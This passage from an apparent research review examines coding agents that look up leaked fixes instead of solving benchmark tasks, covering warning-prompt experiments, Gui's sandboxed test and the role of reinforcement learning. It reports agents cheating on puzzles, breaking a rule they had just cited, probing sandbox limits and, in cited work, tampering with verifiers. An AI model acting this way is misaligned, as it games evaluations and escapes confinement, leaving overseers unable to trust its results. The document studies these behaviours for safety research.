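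This produced 1,518 trajectories. The team excluded 23 from one model because it had mostly ended those runs without doing anything, so the averages for the standard instruction cover 21 models. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every trajectory, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

| Instruction | Attempts with any cheating | Passes | Passes with cheating | Solved without cheating |
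|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 210 | 78 | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 204 | 30 | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 185 | 11 | 34.4% |

The severe warning removed about three quarters of the cheating, slightly less than the Principled prompt removed in NVIDIA's test on SWE-bench Multilingual. Honest solutions rose partly because of how they are counted. An agent that looks up the answer to a puzzle it could have solved alone is counted as cheating, so if it stops looking and solves the puzzle itself, that adds to the honest total.

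Total passes fell somewhat under the severe warning. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 puzzles with the standard instruction and 14 with the severe one. The researchers estimate that a difference of up to four puzzles could be chance, so the warning may have caused this drop of six. With so many models compared, though, one or two will show a drop this large by luck.

The full paper does not support the claim in a blog version of the study (Kouremetis, 2026) that the warnings backfired for four models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, went from one cheated pass to two under the standard instruction. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest increase, from 7 puzzles with attempted cheating to 16, but its count fell to zero under the severe warning. Kouremetis and colleagues report that this increase coincided with unusually long sessions and is not statistically significant after correction for the number of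 comparisons.

The evidence that warnings changed how agents cheated is stronger. Web searches for solutions fell from 161 cases to 25, while attempts to find the answer inside the test's systems rose from 15 to 20. Seven models made such attempts only under the severe warning. In seven cases under that warning, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

### An instruction during training

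Both studies tested finished models. An instruction that most rollouts follow could become less effective during reinforcement learning, because the few rollouts that ignore it and copy the fix would earn more reward than those that follow it, and training would reinforce the copying.

Rewarding a lookup that the instruction forbids would be worse than rewarding the same lookup without an instruction, because the model would also learn that disobeying can be rewarded. An instruction is therefore useful in training mainly alongside a monitor that withholds the reward. It makes a penalty fairer, as Poolside argued for its own prompt, but does not replace one.

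### Gui's test with no answer to find

Instructions would be less necessary if agents searched only where an answer was likely to exist. Gui tested whether they do in November 2026, using 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The tasks came from a private training collection, so none had appeared in a public benchmark. Each model attempted each task three times in a hardened container with no network connection. The models could read and analyse the code but not change it.

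Gui tested eight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi, MiniMax and the developer of GLM, along with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Most began with an honest attempt and searched the Git history and the disk only when they got stuck. Some also tested the limits of the sandbox, the isolated system that confines the agent. Gui considers this the most serious behaviour, since the same actions on a programmer's own computer could reach private files.

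In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trying to fix a timing fault in Linux's networking code. It reasoned, "It's a benchmark setup, often they clone the repo at base commit", and looked for later commits that the setup might have left behind. It found none and went back to the task. The agent knew it was probably taking a test, so its search can't be excused on the grounds that it thought the task was ordinary maintenance.

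GLM-5.3-Flash behaved differently on an FFmpeg task. It recalled that the project had published a fix, tried to download the current file, and looked for other branches when the download failed. Then it worked out its own fix from the code. The tasks were private, but the published fixes came from public projects, so models could have memorized them.

The results can't be compared with NVIDIA's rate. Gui records which kinds of search appeared in any of a model's three runs on a task, so a model that searched in one run looks the same as one that searched in all three. Some of the listed behaviour is also ordinary work. On a task about a build failure, every model looked through the installed packages, which Gui accepts was probably part of the repair.

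The models varied widely. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash searched in nine, while Kimi K2.7 Code did nothing suspicious apart from inspecting packages for the build failure. No model searched on the two tasks that asked for a corrected MIME type entry and a corrected email address. This fits Gui's claim that difficulty prompts the search. However, Gui measures difficulty indirectly, by how much the reward varied between attempts, and the reward would vary very little on a task that every model always fails.

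### Why Opus 4.8 hardly searched

Opus 4.8's only recorded search across all 20 tasks was the package inspection for the build failure. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem people reported in 2025. That is hard to accept because Cursor found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes on SWE-bench Pro. In Dreadnode's test without a warning, it also attempted to cheat on 15 of 23 puzzles, the highest rate of all 22 models.

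Chance does not explain the difference. If Opus 4.8 had a 5% chance of searching in each run, the probability of seeing no searches in 60 runs would be about 5%, assuming the runs were independent. Different definitions can't explain it either, because most of the copying that Cursor found came from the web, and Gui counts even failed attempts to download the fix.

The missing network connection is also a weak explanation for why Opus 4.8 did not try. It would have kept the agent from succeeding, but the agent would have had to try to find that out, and the other models did try.

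The model's sensitivity to its instructions is a more plausible explanation. In Dreadnode's study, a short instruction reduced the number of puzzles on which it made an attempt from 15 to 2, and the severe warning reduced it to none. Dreadnode had also given the agents a search tool, which they could have taken as an invitation to use it. Cursor observed more lookups when it told the model to keep working without stopping. Gui's agents had file tools and a command line but no dedicated web tool, and the harness put them in a planning mode that blocked changes. Opus 4.8 may have taken this as a request to analyse the code it had been given.

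Memorization could also be part of the explanation. Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM are among the best-known public projects, and a model that has memorized a fix can reproduce it without searching. Gui would have counted those runs as honest. Running Opus 4.8 on Gui's tasks with Cursor's prompt, and again with the network on, would help separate these explanations.

### The evidence for a learned habit

Gui argues that the searching is a "learned shortcut" that models acquired in training environments with leaked answers and kept after the leaks were gone. Every model had the same harness and instructions, so the differences between them must come from how companies trained them. But those differences need not come from reinforcement learning on leaky tasks, because models also learn from public text and from the recorded work of programmers and other models.

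Gui also notes that different models used similar sequences of commands. They could have learned these from the same kind of leak or from the same manuals, since Git's handbook explains how to recover lost commits. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's remark about benchmark setups could likewise come from experience in such containers or from the many public discussions of the SWE-bench leak.

In training runs described by Xiaomi and Snowflake, models searched the history more and more as training went on, which shows that reinforcement learning can produce the habit. Neither result shows whether the models would have kept searching in a clean container. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training agents on several kinds of task together, provides slightly more evidence. Its developers saw agents recover existing solutions both in training and on separate benchmarks. In training, one agent copied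 finished code from a build folder, and on a Django benchmark task, another printed the fix with `git show`. But the benchmark containers also held answers, so they were not clean either.

Kim and colleagues trained FrogNano on about 1,500 synthetic tasks, which have no published fix to copy. Over successive rounds, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.1% to 61.5%, while attempted hacks of all kinds stayed at or below 3%. This is some evidence that the habit grows only when it is rewarded, though FrogNano is a very small model and a larger one might have behaved differently. SWE-Master's agent likewise searched less after training with the relevant Git commands blocked.

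Gui's other claim, that the behaviour is not a sign of intelligence, has better support. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how many puzzles a model solved honestly and how often it tried to cheat. They report that AISI reached a similar conclusion and attributed much of the difference between models to the details of their alignment training.

None of these studies tested the same model in a sealed container before and after training on leaky tasks. Reinforcement learning on leaked answers is a likely cause of the habit, but it is unknown how much it contributed to the searching by the models Gui tested.

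### Whether the habit spreads to other misconduct

A learned habit of copying would be more worrying if it led to other kinds of misconduct. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack in coding environments also became misaligned in unrelated situations. But those hacks involved verifier tampering, such as ending the test program early with a code that signals success. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) follows the Anthropic study's set-up with smaller models and also trains them on a grader that accepts wrong solutions. The result may not carry over to solution retrieval. A copied fix is correct code and looking one up is often legitimate, so a model could learn to do it without learning to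 deceive anyone. The risk is probably greater if the prompt forbids copying and training rewards it anyway.
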